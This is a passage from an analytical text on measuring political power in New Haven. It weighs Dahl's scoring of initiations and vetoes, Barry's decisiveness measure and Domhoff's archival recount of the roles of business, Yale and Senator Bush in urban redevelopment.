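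Real disputes also end in ways that a tally of wins and losses distorts. *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* used an approach like Dahl's to trace who originated proposals in five Pittsburgh disputes. Four took place between 1949 and 1960:

- In Highland Park, residents stopped the city from building an amphitheatre for the Civic Light Opera.
- In the Lower Triangle, merchants and property owners failed to stop the clearance of seventy parcels for offices and apartments.
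- In St. Clair and Spring Hill–City View, residents failed to keep out public housing.
- In the Lower Hill, parishioners failed to save St. Peter's Church from demolition.

The city therefore has three successes and its opponents have one. But the Highland Park residents won their veto only by giving the city land in exchange for its promise to put the amphitheatre elsewhere. The Lower Hill dispute is hard to weight, because the parishioners were fighting over one church inside a project that cleared 1,324 buildings. It is a minor defeat if only the church is counted, but by far the largest clearance on the list if the whole project is. Counting only the church is fairer, because most of the other buildings had already gone when the parishioners protested.

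The fifth dispute took place about half a century later, when the mayor wanted to demolish 60 buildings and remove 125 businesses. Neighbourhood leaders and preservationists objected, and the dispute led to face-to-face planning of alternatives, with opponents taking part. Neither "adopted" nor "rejected" describes this well. One remedy is to score the mayor's original plan and the later alternatives as separate proposals. Another is to measure how far the final plan moved from each side's position. For example, if opponents wanted to save all 60 buildings and the final plan demolished 15, they would have got three-quarters of what they wanted. This measure works for a number of buildings but is much harder to apply to a choice between different kinds of plan.

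### What counts as a veto

Morriss points out that Dahl never defined a veto, and takes it to mean that one person, or at least a minority, prevents a measure from passing. He agrees that such a person is powerful, but thinks the true counterpart of initiating a policy is initiating opposition to it, and allows that Dahl may have meant this by "veto".

The two definitions can give very different scores. For example, a council of nine might reject a proposal by six votes to three. If a veto requires a minority to block something, nobody gets a success, because a majority defeated the proposal in the ordinary way. If a veto means starting the opposition, the councillor who organized the six gets one success. A careless researcher might give all six a success. Because an adopted proposal usually produces only one, people who vote against proposals would then look far more influential than people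 who get them adopted.

Morriss's alternative is better for most purposes because it treats support and opposition alike. It requires more evidence, though, because the researcher has to find out who organized the opposition, which a record of the votes will not show. In the dispute over Lebov's metal houses, at least three parties could be credited with the veto: the person who first organized the neighbours, the neighbours as a group, and the politicians who took their side. Crediting each of them with a full success would overstate the number of vetoes. The most informative record would credit the organizer with initiating the opposition and list the others as people whose help he needed.

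Formal authority also needs separate treatment. A mayor may have the legal power to veto an ordinance but use it because a party chairman told him to. The scorer therefore has to check who asked for the veto as well as who formally issued it.

### Credit for the person who speaks first

The same problem affects successful proposals. Morriss's example is Sydney Silverman, a British member of Parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged the order of business so that it would pass. Silverman initiated the bill and Parliament adopted it, so it counts as a success for him under Dahl's rule. But Morriss argues that Silverman did not have the power to pass it on his own. The government had that power but would get no credit for initiating anything.

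Taking the credit away from Silverman would be a mistake, because without him there might have been no bill for the government to rescue. A better record would have one column for the person who made the proposal and another for anyone whose help was necessary to pass it. Lee would probably score well in both, and Yale and the state highway department would appear in the second for Oak Street.

Credit also depends on how far back the researcher looks. Hunter found that nine business leaders and four officials and other professionals had worked out the main lines of Atlanta's renewal programme before they set up a broader official committee to carry it out. A researcher who began with the committee's minutes would credit whoever presented the plan there. In New Haven, Rotival initiated the proposal if it is defined as "clear Oak Street," but Lee and Logue did if it is defined as "clear Oak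 Street under this federal contract."

A defender of Dahl could answer that ideas for improving a city are common, and that initiating a policy means pushing a particular plan until officials have to decide on it. This seems right, but it makes the score partly circular. People who push hard enough to get a decision also tend to win, so if only serious efforts count as initiations, initiators will usually succeed. The researcher can reduce the problem by fixing a standard before looking at the outcomes. For instance, an initiation could require a written proposal to a body with the authority to adopt it, whether or not the body did.

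### Blocking that leaves no trace

Dahl's account makes vetoes especially important for judging the power of business. As Domhoff summarizes it, the downtown business community could often block proposals that directly affected its economic interests but seldom initiated anything. Blocking is also easier to miss than initiating, since a private objection can stop a plan before anyone records it.

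Consider a mayor whose staff think of five projects and a bank that dislikes two of them. The same influence could produce three different scores:

- The mayor announces all five, the bank fights two in public, and the council rejects those two. The mayor has three successes and two defeats, and the bank has two vetoes.
- The staff draft all five, the bank objects to two in private, and the mayor drops them. The public record gives the mayor three successes and no defeats, and the bank nothing. The drafts and letters would reveal the two vetoes.
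- The staff expect the bank to object to two projects and never draft them. Both the public record and the files show three successes for the mayor and nothing for the bank.

Political scientists call the last case anticipated reactions, a term that goes back to a 1937 book by Carl Friedrich. It is a form of Dahl's indirect influence, and it was routine in New Haven. Lee and his two chief redevelopment officials drew up their plan in secret, then tested it for what Dahl calls "feasibility and acceptability" among businessmen before the public heard of it. According to *Contentious Urban Redevelopment*, they thought they needed business support to win the trust of other groups, and the secrecy gave them time to get it. A plan that survived this process would probably meet little opposition from business, so a researcher who scored only the public stage would credit Lee with an easy success.

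The private test should therefore have its own entry in the record, with credit to the businessmen for any changes they obtained.

This would help with the bank that objects in private but not with projects that nobody drafted. In reply to critics who stressed such hidden influence, Wolfinger argued that the idea rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and that none of the critics, including those who introduced it, had studied it empirically. Lee also anticipated many people's reactions. He stood for election every two years, so he presumably dropped ideas that voters or unions would have hated. A researcher who credits the bank with every project Lee never proposed would, by the same reasoning, have to credit the voters too. Without evidence about particular projects, it is fairest to leave these cases out of the totals and say so.

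### Winning and making a difference

A person who supports the winning side in every dispute may have affected none of them. The political theorist Brian Barry examined this possibility in the article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" *Power and Luck* (2012), a critique of rational-choice accounts of power, quotes Barry's definition of power as the ability to change outcomes "from what they would otherwise have been in the direction he desires." By this definition, getting what one wants is not enough to show power, because one might have got it anyway.

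Barry called the probability that someone gets the outcome he wants his success. His luck is the probability that he would get it without trying, and the difference between them is his decisiveness:

decisiveness = success − luck

For example, Evans sits on a committee of five that decides by majority vote. She moves ten motions, and the committee passes all of them. The other four members wanted all ten, and if she had not moved a motion, one of them would have. Her success is 10 out of 10, or 1. Her luck is also 1, because the committee would have passed all ten motions without her, so her decisiveness is 1 − 1 = 0.

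Grant, an outsider, brings ten proposals to the same committee and gets five adopted. Only one of the five would have passed without his efforts, so his success is 0.5, his luck is 0.1 and his decisiveness is 0.4. In Dahl's tally, Evans has ten successes and Grant has five, which gives Evans two-thirds of the total even though Grant changed four outcomes and Evans changed none.

Counting only contested decisions would remove Evans's successes if nobody opposed her motions. But if residents objected to all ten and the committee still passed each one by five votes to none, she would still have ten successes over real opposition and a decisiveness of zero. Researchers can see which side won a disagreement, but they also have to ask whether that side needed this particular member.

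Barry's measure has difficulties too. Like Evans, any one of the other four committee members could have stayed home without changing the result, so each has a decisiveness of zero, even though the committee plainly decided the matter. A researcher can resolve this by asking what would have happened without the whole group, but must first decide who belongs to it.

Barry also defined power as an ability, and a record of past decisions may not reveal an ability that nobody needed to use. If the other four members had split evenly, Evans's vote would have settled the result. If each of them were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 6 times in 16, or 37.5 per cent. So the fact that Evans did not affect the outcomes of the ten motions does not show that she could never affect one. The First New Haven National Bank might likewise score zero for years while keeping the power to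 stop almost anything, if Grabino was right that nothing could happen in the town without its support.

Another complication is that some groups are consistently lucky. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding, 2003) defends the idea of systematic luck against Barry's criticisms. A group has systematic luck when it predictably gets what it wants, without trying, because of how its society works. Downtown landowners are an example. In the political scientist Paul Peterson's account of American cities, elected officials pursue private investment because it raises tax revenue and helps them win votes, and land use is the main thing they can control. A mayor in that position may redevelop downtown for his own reasons, and the landowners benefit whether or not they ask. *Power and Luck* argues that the limits of the rational-choice approach become particularly clear in the attempt to separate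 power from luck. The objection has force because a group that officials routinely serve has an advantage worth studying, even if "power" is the wrong word for it.

Luck and anticipated reactions can look the same in the record, since in both cases the landowners do nothing and get what they want. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask what would have happened if the landowners had wanted something else. They had indirect influence if Lee would have changed his plan in response, and were lucky if he would have gone ahead anyway.

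Answering this question requires evidence from cases where the two sides wanted different things. Suppose a plan for a new road would take part of a bank's car park, and the bank objects. If the road is moved for the bank but not for a small shopkeeper who makes a similar objection, the bank's other easy successes are more likely to reflect influence. A researcher would learn more from two or three such comparisons than from another ten unopposed adoptions.

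## Comparing leaders across issues with the city's notables

A tally of successes ranks people within one issue-area. To say who governed New Haven, Dahl had to find out whether the same people led in several areas and what kind of people they were. *Who Governs?* asks which social strata the leaders and subleaders came from, and how far those in different areas came from the same strata. Dahl also wanted to know how far they agreed and how they settled their disagreements, but those questions depend more on the reconstructed decisions than on lists of names.

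### The same people or different people

Lee and Logue led in redevelopment, Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education led in the schools, and party leaders chose the candidates for mayor. Lee was near the top in at least two areas, while most other leaders specialized in one. This fits Dahl's description of an executive-centered coalition, in which, in its extreme form, only one leader has great influence in every part.

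The result counts against the idea that a few private citizens ran everything, since the same names should then appear across issues. But it depends on how the researcher divides the issues. If redevelopment were split into highways, housing and downtown renewal, Lee and Logue would probably lead in three areas instead of one. It also depends on how many people are counted as leaders, because two lists of thirty can share more names than two lists of three.

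The standard of comparison matters even more. Suppose two issue areas have twenty leaders each, and one person is on both lists. That overlap is tiny for a ruling elite. But if the leaders were picked at random from 120,000 adults, the expected overlap would be 20 × 20 ÷ 120,000, or about 0.003 people, so one shared leader is about 300 times what chance would produce. Whether an overlap is large depends on whether the researcher is testing the hypothesis of a ruling elite or of random selection.

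Counting names also misses a group that acts through different members. If a bank had one director on a redevelopment committee and another on the Board of Finance, the two lists would have nobody in common. Dahl therefore needed to compare the leaders with a group he had defined in advance.

### How Dahl compiled the two lists

The 231 Social Notables were families who had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club, where well-off parents presented their daughters to society, in 1951, 1958 or 1959. The 238 Economic Notables, as Domhoff lists the criteria, were people in any of these categories:

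1. the president or board chairman of a company whose property was among the city's fifty highest assessments in any year from 1953 to 1957
2. anyone, alone or in a group, who owned property assessed at $250,000 or more in those years
3. anyone who was a director of at least three firms, counting only those with property assessed at $250,000, manufacturers with fifty employees and retailers with 25
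4. every director of a New Haven bank

At the average ratio of assessments to prices in 1957, a property assessed at $250,000 would have sold for about $500,000. Under the third and fourth rules, a seat on the board of even the smallest bank was enough to qualify a man, but a seat on the board of one large manufacturer was not.

Only 24 people were on both the social and economic lists of notables, about a tenth of each list. Wolfinger used this against critics who treated the two groups as one. Dahl concluded that most of the city's leading businessmen were not members of its social elite, which fitted his larger argument about how inequality in New Haven had changed.

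### Cumulative and dispersed inequalities

Inequalities are cumulative when a person who is much better off in one resource, such as wealth, is usually better off in almost every other, including social standing, education and public office. They are dispersed when different people lead in different resources. A city with dispersed inequalities is still unequal, but someone there who lacks money may have votes or official authority to use against someone who has it.

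Dahl thought that New Haven had moved from the first condition to the second in about a century, and he traced the change through the occupations and backgrounds of its mayors:

- **Patricians, 1784 to 1841.** A small group of Congregationalists, mostly supporters of the Federalist party, had the highest social standing, the best education and the most wealth. They also held the main public offices.
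- **Entrepreneurs, 1842 to 1898.** Manufacturers took over the leading positions in business and government, while the old families kept their social standing and education.
- **Ex-plebes, 1899 to 1953.** These were politicians from immigrant, working-class families. They had little social standing, but they were popular with voters, and popularity won them office.

The patricians had ruled openly and held the offices themselves. By the 1950s, when Dahl looked for an elite in New Haven, wealthy and socially prominent people seldom held high office. He reasoned that if they still dominated the city's politics, they must be doing so covertly.

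Petras disputes both the early and later parts of the history. For the early period, he points out that half of the twelve mayors elected between 1793 and 1839 opposed the Federalists, and that only 26 per cent of the population was Congregationalist in 1787. The first elected mayor, Roger Sherman, was a farmer's son who had worked as a shoemaker. For the later period, Petras notes that law was the most common occupation among the ex-plebe mayors, as it had been among the patricians, and that only one ex-plebe mayor, a business agent for the Cigar Workers, represented organized labour. He argues that most mayors in all three periods belonged to the socioeconomic elite by the time they were elected.

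The early evidence weakens the picture of a united oligarchy, because competing parties evidently shared the mayor's office. Petras's point about the ex-plebes is less damaging, because Dahl was interested in where politicians came from and whose votes they depended on. A prosperous lawyer from an immigrant neighbourhood could still lose his office if that neighbourhood turned against him.

Petras also explains the same facts differently. He argues that as companies grew national and government became more centralized, running New Haven mattered less to the rich, so they left local office to people of lower status. He supports this with the Lynds' account of Muncie, where the mayor and councilmen lost prestige as business grew. The explanation is plausible for executives of national companies but fits local businessmen less well. They still filled most seats on New Haven's Board of Finance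 in the 1950s, which suggests they cared what the city government did.

Petras has a stronger case about how far the New Haven story applies elsewhere. Dahl wrote that industry had concentrated political resources in the United States as a whole, where it followed a fairly equal farming society, but had dispersed them in New Haven, where it followed an oligarchy. If so, New Haven was atypical in the one respect the history was about. *Model City*, a later rereading of the book in The American Prospect, calls economic and political inequality in the United States "surely" cumulative by the time of writing, and adds that Dahl took a darker view in his later work.

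A direct test of whether inequalities are dispersed would measure several resources for the same people and see how closely they go together. Dahl's figures by ward allow only a crude version of this test. The ward with the highest incomes did not have the most college-educated adults, and the poorest ward, excluding the one full of students, did not have the fewest. Dispersed inequality would produce this pattern, but so would a strong relationship between income and schooling with a few exceptions. Comparing all 33 wards would distinguish the two explanations, but it would not show how closely income and schooling go together for individuals.

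### Ten per cent and twenty-seven times

The base-rate problem arises when a very small group makes up a modest share of the participants in something. Domhoff reports Dahl's figures for redevelopment, in which Social and Economic Notables were only about 10 per cent of the participants but were 27 times more numerous than expected by chance. Either figure alone would mislead a reader.

If both figures describe the same people, dividing one by the other gives the share that chance would produce:

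10% ÷ 27 = 0.37%

The two lists contain 445 different names, which is 0.37 per cent of about 120,000. One would expect a city of roughly 160,000 people to have about that many adults, so the figures are consistent.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a total of 500 people took part in redevelopment. About two of them would be notables by chance, but there were 50. One in nine notables took part, compared with about one in 266 of everyone else. Yet the other 450 participants, nine in ten of the total, were not notables.

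The number 27 supports the claim that a notable was far more likely than an ordinary resident to be involved in redevelopment, and the 10 per cent figure supports the claim that most of those involved were not notables. Neither figure measures who got proposals adopted or blocked. Dahl played down the first figure partly because many of the notables sat on the Citizens Action Commission, which in his view did little but approve the mayor's proposals. That is a good reason not to treat the figure as a measure of direct influence. But Mayor Lee chose the commission's members, so the overrepresentation shows whose support he thought he needed, which is some evidence of indirect influence.

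The same reasoning applies to the 10 per cent. Committees with hundreds of members add many people to the total, most of whom had no more effect on policy than the notables who sat beside them. If ten people decided matters and two of them were notables, the notables' share of the decision-makers would be 20 per cent, whatever their share of the 500. If all ten were city officials, it would be zero. The useful figure is the notables' share of the successes, which cannot be worked out from participation.

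Widening the definition of the elite usually raises its share of participants but lowers the ratio of that share to what chance would predict. If a researcher doubled the list to 890 names and their share of participants rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the ratio would fall from 27 to about 20. A critic who wants to show that the elite was prominent can therefore quote the larger share, while a defender can quote the smaller ratio from the same list.

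The ratio also depends on the choice of population. About 300 of the 445 notables lived outside the city, so comparing the whole list with the city's adults is not quite right. Including enough suburban residents to double the population would halve the chance share and raise the ratio to 54.

Chance also affects how to interpret a count of zero, such as the absence of Economic Notables from the eight school decisions. There were 238 Economic Notables among 120,000 adults. If 100 people took part in those decisions, the same number of randomly chosen adults would include an average of 0.2 Economic Notables, and usually none. Their absence is evidence against the claim that they ran the schools, but not evidence that they avoided the subject more than other people did.

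Dahl concluded that the Economic Notables were just one of many groups from which influential individuals "sporadically emerge", and that almost anything said about them could be said equally well of half a dozen other groups. The ratio for redevelopment raises a doubt about this, at least for participation. To justify the comparison, he would need the same calculation for the other groups, such as union officials or lawyers. Some of them might well be just as overrepresented, because people who hold office in any organization are more likely to be asked to join a committee.

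### Domhoff's recount by clubs and directorships

Domhoff thinks Dahl drew his lists so badly that their small overlap means nothing, so he replaced both. He counted as the social elite anyone who belonged to at least one of three clubs: the Lawn Club (about 500 local members), the Graduate Club (a little over 400), and the New Haven Country Club (about 650). He based this on a 1958 study of New Haven by August Hollingshead and Fredrick Redlich, who had found that club membership was the most accurate sign of a family's class.

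The total is the sum of the three memberships, corrected for people who belonged to more than one club. The Lawn Club and Graduate Club shared 113 members, the Lawn Club and Country Club 76, and the Country Club and Graduate Club 56, while 17 people belonged to all three. With 430 members in the Graduate Club, that gives 500 + 430 + 650 − 113 − 76 − 56 + 17 = 1,352, which agrees with Domhoff's figure of about 1,350 families. He puts these families at 0.8 per cent of the population of New Haven County.

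Domhoff mapped the business community by tracing interlocking directorships, which exist when one person sits on the boards of two companies. He started with the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank, the city's largest, and followed their seats on other boards. The resulting network contained 54 firms with assets of at least $1 million, as well as the five law firms that had four or more partners. Domhoff's main article gives 60 as the total number of New Haven firms with assets of at least $1 million, but his supplement gives 69. The second figure is probably better because the supplement names its source, Dun and Bradstreet's *Million Dollar Directory* for 1959, and one of the two may be a misprint. The network included 78 per cent of these firms if the total was 69, and 90 per cent if it was 60.

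Domhoff then checked how many people in several business groups belonged to at least one of the clubs.

| Group | People | In at least one club |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's Economic Notables | 238 | 43% |
| Local people on Dahl's list who were also in the network | 139 | 70% |
| All local directors and law partners in the network | 319 | 56% |
| Local people in the network on two or more boards | 91 | 80% |
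| Directors of the First New Haven National Bank | 25 | 96% (24 people) |

The first two rows explain much of the disagreement. Forty-three per cent of 238 is about 102 people, and 70 per cent of 139 is about 97. So only about five of the other 99 people on Dahl's list belonged to a club. His Economic Notables combined two groups: directors of connected firms, most of whom moved in the same social circles, and other property owners and businessmen, few of whom did.

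Among the 99, Domhoff counts 22 directors of two small banks, 30 local owners such as car dealers and motel owners, 14 people who had died or given up their directorships by 1959, and eight executives of companies based elsewhere. He regards most of these as padding that hid a cohesive business community. Leaving out the 30 owners makes sense in a study of large companies, but much less sense in a study of everyone wealthy enough to influence a mayor.

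Domhoff objects that people on the social list from the 1951 ball might have retired or died by 1958. This could affect only about 33 of Dahl's 231 entries, since Domhoff found 198 couples or individuals on the lists for the two later years. His stronger objection is that almost a third of the guests in those two years were Yale administrators or professors, who were unlikely to be company directors. But even removing both groups, and assuming that all 24 overlapping people remain, raises the overlap only from 10 to 18 per cent of the social list. Most of the difference between Dahl's result and Domhoff's comes from the length of the list.

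Domhoff's social elite was nearly six times as large as Dahl's, but it included only a little over four times as many Economic Notables, 102 against 24. The longer list therefore does not show a closer connection between wealth and standing than Dahl's own figures did. If Dahl's two lists had been unrelated, about half a person would have been expected on both (231 × 238 ÷ 120,000), so 24 was already about fifty times the expected number. Dahl was wrong to treat this overlap as a sign that the two elites had little to do with each other. Domhoff's recount is still valuable because it shows how many connected businessmen the debutante list left out.

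The recount also indicates closer ties between Yale and local business than Dahl had described. Domhoff found that eleven Yale trustees, officers and professors held fifteen seats on the boards of thirteen local companies. Charles O'Hearn, assistant to the university's president, was a director of the First New Haven National Bank. But four of the eleven were emeritus, so their seats are weaker evidence of ties to the university's current leaders.

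### The quarrel over who was excluded

Dahl replied in 1979 and, according to Domhoff, accused him of excluding Jews and Italians from the New Haven elite. Domhoff answered that the clubs had excluded them, admitting no Jews and very few Italian-Americans. Many of the small bankers and property owners on Dahl's list came from those groups. These men could not have appeared on a list of debutante guests, so including them guaranteed a small overlap. Domhoff also says that Dahl relied on a draft by Polsby, who later changed it in response to Domhoff's criticism.

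Domhoff is right on the narrow point. A list of a city's social elite has to follow the rules of the people who controlled admission to that elite, however ugly those rules were, and a researcher can describe the rules without endorsing them.

But the exclusion also supports Dahl's theory. A Jewish owner of property worth half a million dollars who could not join the Lawn Club had wealth without social standing, which is what Dahl meant by dispersed inequality. Removing such people from the comparison makes wealth and standing look more cumulative than they were. Domhoff's figures for the best-connected businessmen still hold, since nearly all the directors of the largest bank belonged to the clubs. Inequality seems to have been cumulative at the top of New Haven's business world and dispersed among the people just below it.

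That conclusion is about resources, and people can have resources without using them to win. A person can belong to three clubs, for example, without ever proposing or blocking anything. Domhoff himself calls the overlap between the lists a minor part of Dahl's project.

Domhoff's strongest finding is that the First New Haven National Bank had 52 connections to 28 other organizations, more than any other firm. The Connecticut Savings Bank came next, with 43 connections to 22. Domhoff says the First New Haven's position is not a result of starting the network with that bank. He sees it as support for Harold Grabino's description of the bank as "at the top of the power structure," but he grants that it does not prove Grabino right and only makes the idea worth investigating. Shared directors could have passed information between companies and helped them agree on what they wanted from city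 hall. Showing that they did would require letters, minutes and other records of what the bank and its allies asked for.

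## Checking the account against the archives: business, Yale and redevelopment

Dahl's team learned about redevelopment mostly from the people running it. Domhoff checked their story against documents, many from before Lee became mayor, and published the results in *Who Really Rules?* (1978), which he extended online in 2005. He concluded that Yale and downtown businesses had wanted the programme first, supplied what it needed and gained the most from it, while Lee managed it for them.

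This conclusion fits his general theory. City power structures, as Domhoff argues in *Power at the Local Level*, are land-based growth coalitions, alliances of people who want to see land used more intensively. Their opponents are usually the neighbourhoods they want to build on. If the theory is right, bankers, utilities and large landowners should have been pressing for renewal long before a mayor took it up, and he looked for signs of this in five sets of records:

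- minutes and newsletters of the Chamber of Commerce
- files of the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency
- Yale's administrative files and the papers of Maurice Rotival, the city's planner
- transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl gave him in 1975
- the papers of Lee and Logue, which the Yale library opened from the 1990s onward

### Plans and delays before Lee

In his 1943 report, Rotival set aside the Oak Street area for institutions. In 1944 the architect Douglas Orr went further in a report on the city's housing. Orr's clients included Yale, its medical school, the hospital and the telephone company. He argued that the land was too valuable for low-rent housing and should go to downtown business, highways, professional buildings near the hospital, and homes for hospital and university people. Domhoff says this is exactly what happened a decade later. The general pattern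 of land use did match Orr's proposal, but the city added the telephone company's headquarters and a hospital extension at a late stage, and Yale never built the housing.

The same files give little support to the idea that Yale was behind these early plans. Domhoff searched the papers of Yale's senior officials and interviewed the planners, and found no sign that those officials cared about the plans. When the City Plan Commission asked Yale in 1941 about its plans for growth, Yale replied that it had none. Domhoff's account of Yale's later role is more believable because he reports this evidence.

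Dahl blamed the slow progress after 1943 on the cost, the lack of a political process for agreeing on a plan, and officials who saw more to lose than to gain. Domhoff thinks the delay was mostly because other projects had to be settled first. Army engineers finished deepening the harbour in 1948, a project that also created 195 acres of new land. The state then had to decide where to put the new turnpike, and the city needed a new site for its food market before it could clear the surrounding area. The Chamber worked on all of these. This is a good explanation for much of the delay, and it shows that business leaders worked on redevelopment through projects missing from Dahl's list of eight decisions.

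Lee and the Chamber both claimed credit for the Redevelopment Agency. Lee told Dahl that Henry Wells, a political scientist, had brought him the new federal law in 1950, and that they and an alderman had drafted the city's measure in Lee's office at Yale. But that July the Chamber's executive committee discussed a letter urging the mayor to create an independent agency, and in its August newsletter the Chamber pointed out that the aldermen had acted shortly afterwards. The newsletter is as self-serving as Lee's story. Domhoff accepts that Wells was among those who pushed for the agency, and says that so many people were waiting for the federal law that looking for a single initiator is futile.

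### Yale and the Oak Street land

Yale began planning for growth after the war. In 1947 its trustees appointed a committee led by fellow trustee Prescott Bush, a Wall Street banker. In January 1950 the committee called for $80 million in gifts over ten years, including $20 million for buildings. It also complained that medical students often lived far from the hospital where they might have night duty.

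In 1951 the Redevelopment Agency brought Rotival back to update his plans. He again proposed starting with Oak Street, this time with institutional buildings and high-rise apartments for students. That October, agency representatives met top Yale officials, who expressed interest. Yale's president, Griswold, then appointed Morris Tyler, a local lawyer and his close friend since college, to deal with the agency. In October 1953, an alumni committee told Yale that developing a twelve-acre site there "looks promising."

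These dates are the strongest evidence in the files against Dahl's account. Two years before Lee's election, under a Republican mayor, the agency had already chosen the site and approached the most likely buyer. Tyler's law firm became the city's counsel on redevelopment in 1954, and he joined Lee's Citizens Action Commission. When Domhoff asked Logue how important Tyler had been, Logue answered, "He was my lawyer." These connections gave Yale an easy way to make its wishes known, but they are not evidence of what Tyler asked for.

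The city could not apply for federal help without naming a private institution willing and able to buy the land. Yale's offer met this requirement, which explains why Lee and Logue praised the offer in public. Dahl nevertheless described Yale as politically weak. Its professors disagreed about politics and often lived outside the city, and its officials feared local hostility because Yale owned far more untaxed property than anyone else.

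The sale of the apartment site in 1957 supports both views. Wolfinger wrote that Lee insisted on open bidding because voters might see a direct sale to Yale as a giveaway. Domhoff found in Dahl's files that rival developers, one of them working with a local Democratic leader, had complained to the federal housing agency, and Lee confirmed to him that the agency had pressured the city. Under the original rules, any bidder could match the highest offer and the city could then choose among them. Wolfinger agreed that this rule seemed meant to let the city choose Yale, and thought that a rival had probably used its political connections to have it removed. Yale stopped bidding at $1,150,000, $100,000 below the winner's limit.

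Yale lost the auction even with the mayor on its side. Griswold told Dahl six months later that "we've won two-thirds of the battle anyway," since someone else would build the apartments and nobody could accuse Yale of taking more land off the tax roll. Domhoff uses this remark to show that major institutions get what they want even when they lose a decision. But if losing an auction counts as evidence of Yale's power, no result could have counted against it. It is fairer to call the outcome a partial success for Yale, which got the housing it wanted nearby but not control of the site. The auction also shows that the city could replace Yale as a buyer by 1957, although it probably could not in 1955, when it needed a buyer to apply.

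### Lunch with the mayor-elect

Lee won the election on 3 November 1953. Six days later, four Chamber leaders asked the city planner, Norris Andrews, how they could press the state highway commissioner to settle the routes of the turnpike and the Oak Street Connector. Andrews told them that the state's highest court still had to rule on whether redevelopment was constitutional, and that he doubted Washington would fully approve the project until someone agreed to pay for the connector.

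On 19 November five Chamber officers had lunch with Lee at the Lawn Club. According to the minutes, they explained "the entire program" to him and he said he entirely agreed with a programme for action. One of them, Mr. Giese, promised him full cooperation and said the Chamber would do anything possible to get a steam shovel working. This account is very hard to reconcile with Lee's complaint to Dahl that business leaders were hesitant. Domhoff calls it a smoking gun on that point, but concedes that it does not prove the Chamber caused the programme.

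Some of the evidence from the lunch favours Lee. He told the officers that the best way to proceed was to form a large citizens' committee, chiefly for public relations. This became the Citizens Action Commission, so he already had a political strategy for the Chamber's programme. He also hardly needed the programme explained, since he had worked for the Chamber from 1939 to 1942 and, as an alderman, had urged the city to set up its planning commission. He may have got his ideas from the Chamber, but he may also have supported planning for as long as its leaders had.

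As evidence of reluctance, he cited three men who had refused to chair the commission. Domhoff found that one had recently had a heart attack and another said he was far too old. The third, who objected that the job was too political, was in his seventies and so inactive that the Chamber's executive director barely knew him. Lee then asked the Chamber's president, another of its directors and the secretary of Yale to find a chairman. They chose Carl Freese, a bank president who had once led the Chamber. Ten of the commission's first 18 members also belonged to the Chamber.

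The transcripts do show a real disagreement. Logue said that Chamber leaders were "very anxious" to start their own commission, outside the mayor's control. He and Lee both remembered that some of these leaders did not want the commission to deal with education. Lee prevailed on both points, since the commission stayed under his sponsorship and education stayed within its scope.

### The bank's bigger plan

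The evidence on Church Street comes largely from Dahl's own transcripts. The New York developer Roger Stevens first planned to rebuild the area privately, but the plan failed when some owners held out for high prices. Lee and Logue then considered smaller, federally funded projects. In the spring of 1956, Logue met six men in the president's office at the First New Haven National Bank. They told him the bank was interested only if Lee did the project "right" and did not widen Orange Street. Logue answered that this would mean depending entirely on federal money, and that Lee would need strong business support.

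Harold Grabino similarly told one of Dahl's assistants that the bank would support the plan if it became "a really big thing," partly because the bank did not want to move for anything less and partly because it wanted the town to grow.

*Who Governs?* does not mention this meeting. It describes Logue drawing the project's boundaries on a map late one night, which Domhoff calls probably the most inaccurate interpretation in the book. The two stories are compatible, since the bank could have demanded a large project and left Logue to decide its boundaries. Omitting the meeting was still a serious mistake. Logue was a proud man with a career to build, and he had no reason to invent a story that gave some of his credit to a bank.

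Domhoff goes too far when he calls the bank's demand Lee's "marching orders." Logue also told Dahl that anyone who knew the city's planning would have found Church Street an easy choice for the next project, because it was close to Oak Street and included the food market. An ambitious mayor may have wanted a large project anyway. Logue mentioned that his staff had a new sketch made after the private plan failed. If the sketch survives in his papers, a researcher could compare it with the final boundaries to see how much the plan grew after the meeting.

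Businessmen and Yale also helped at other points. William Hook, the chairman of United Illuminating, won over a holdout owner named Welch by telling him he would get no sympathy from the business community. When the developer withdrew, Lee had to turn to Yale, which lent $4.5 million in 1962. Wolfinger writes that a Yale trustee who was also a director of Macy's then put Lee back in touch with the store's management. By the end of the summer, Macy's had agreed to build a $5 million store.

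### Senator Bush and the federal grants

Prescott Bush won election to the Senate in 1952 while still a trustee of Yale. He joined the Banking and Currency Committee, which oversaw urban renewal, and co-sponsored the 1954 changes to the law. In March 1955 the head of the federal housing agency answered his inquiry about New Haven's application, confirming that the city could legally add the two blocks it wanted at Oak Street to make up for the land the highway would take.

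The federal government approved the $7.65 million a week before that year's mayoral election, and Lee and Bush announced it together. Domhoff takes this part of the story from the *Harper's* article, which he calls a "puff piece." This is odd because he is usually suspicious of such publicity, although the letter supports the idea that Bush helped.

The evidence is better for Church Street. Ralph Taylor, the director of the Redevelopment Agency, told Dahl that including four residential blocks to make a downtown project qualify was a "perversion" of the rule's purpose. He said the city "had to put pressure on Bush," and that Bush was very helpful in getting the approval. When Bush came to New Haven for trustees' meetings, Lee and Logue took him to lunch at Mory's, a Yale club, and their staff printed material just for him. Letters in the Lee and Logue papers confirm that Bush pressed the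 agency on the project.

Domhoff concludes that Bush cut through the red tape for Yale and downtown business. But the requests in this case came from Lee's staff, and Bush, a Republican, gave a Democratic mayor a popular success by helping. A simpler reading is that Lee had useful access to a senator, largely because of Yale.

The broader evidence for Bush's influence is a comparison of federal grants by state through 1972. Connecticut received $175 per resident, more than any other state. Without New Haven the figure was $132, still higher than in Massachusetts ($110), Pennsylvania ($95), New Jersey ($72) or New York ($70). Domhoff argues that this is evidence of someone with statewide influence rather than of one mayor's powers.

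Even so, statewide influence cannot explain all of New Haven's lead. The rest of Connecticut received 1.2 times as much per resident as Massachusetts and 1.8 times as much as New Jersey. Boston and Newark came closest to New Haven's total. With Connecticut's advantage over their states, Boston would have received about $490 per resident instead of $409, and Newark about $830 instead of $453, still less than New Haven's $1,018. Even if Bush was responsible for all of Connecticut's lead, between $190 and $530 per resident remains unexplained, and the gap would be larger in a comparison with more typical cities.

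The rest may be due to Yale, or to Lee and Logue. Logue later ran redevelopment in Boston, which had the third-highest total, and this is weak evidence for his influence. Bush left the committee about ten years before the figures end, so his direct help cannot explain the later grants.

### Oak Street under both accounts

The two sides often seem to contradict each other because they describe different parts of the same project. The table divides the work on Oak Street into four stages and lists who gets the main credit for each.

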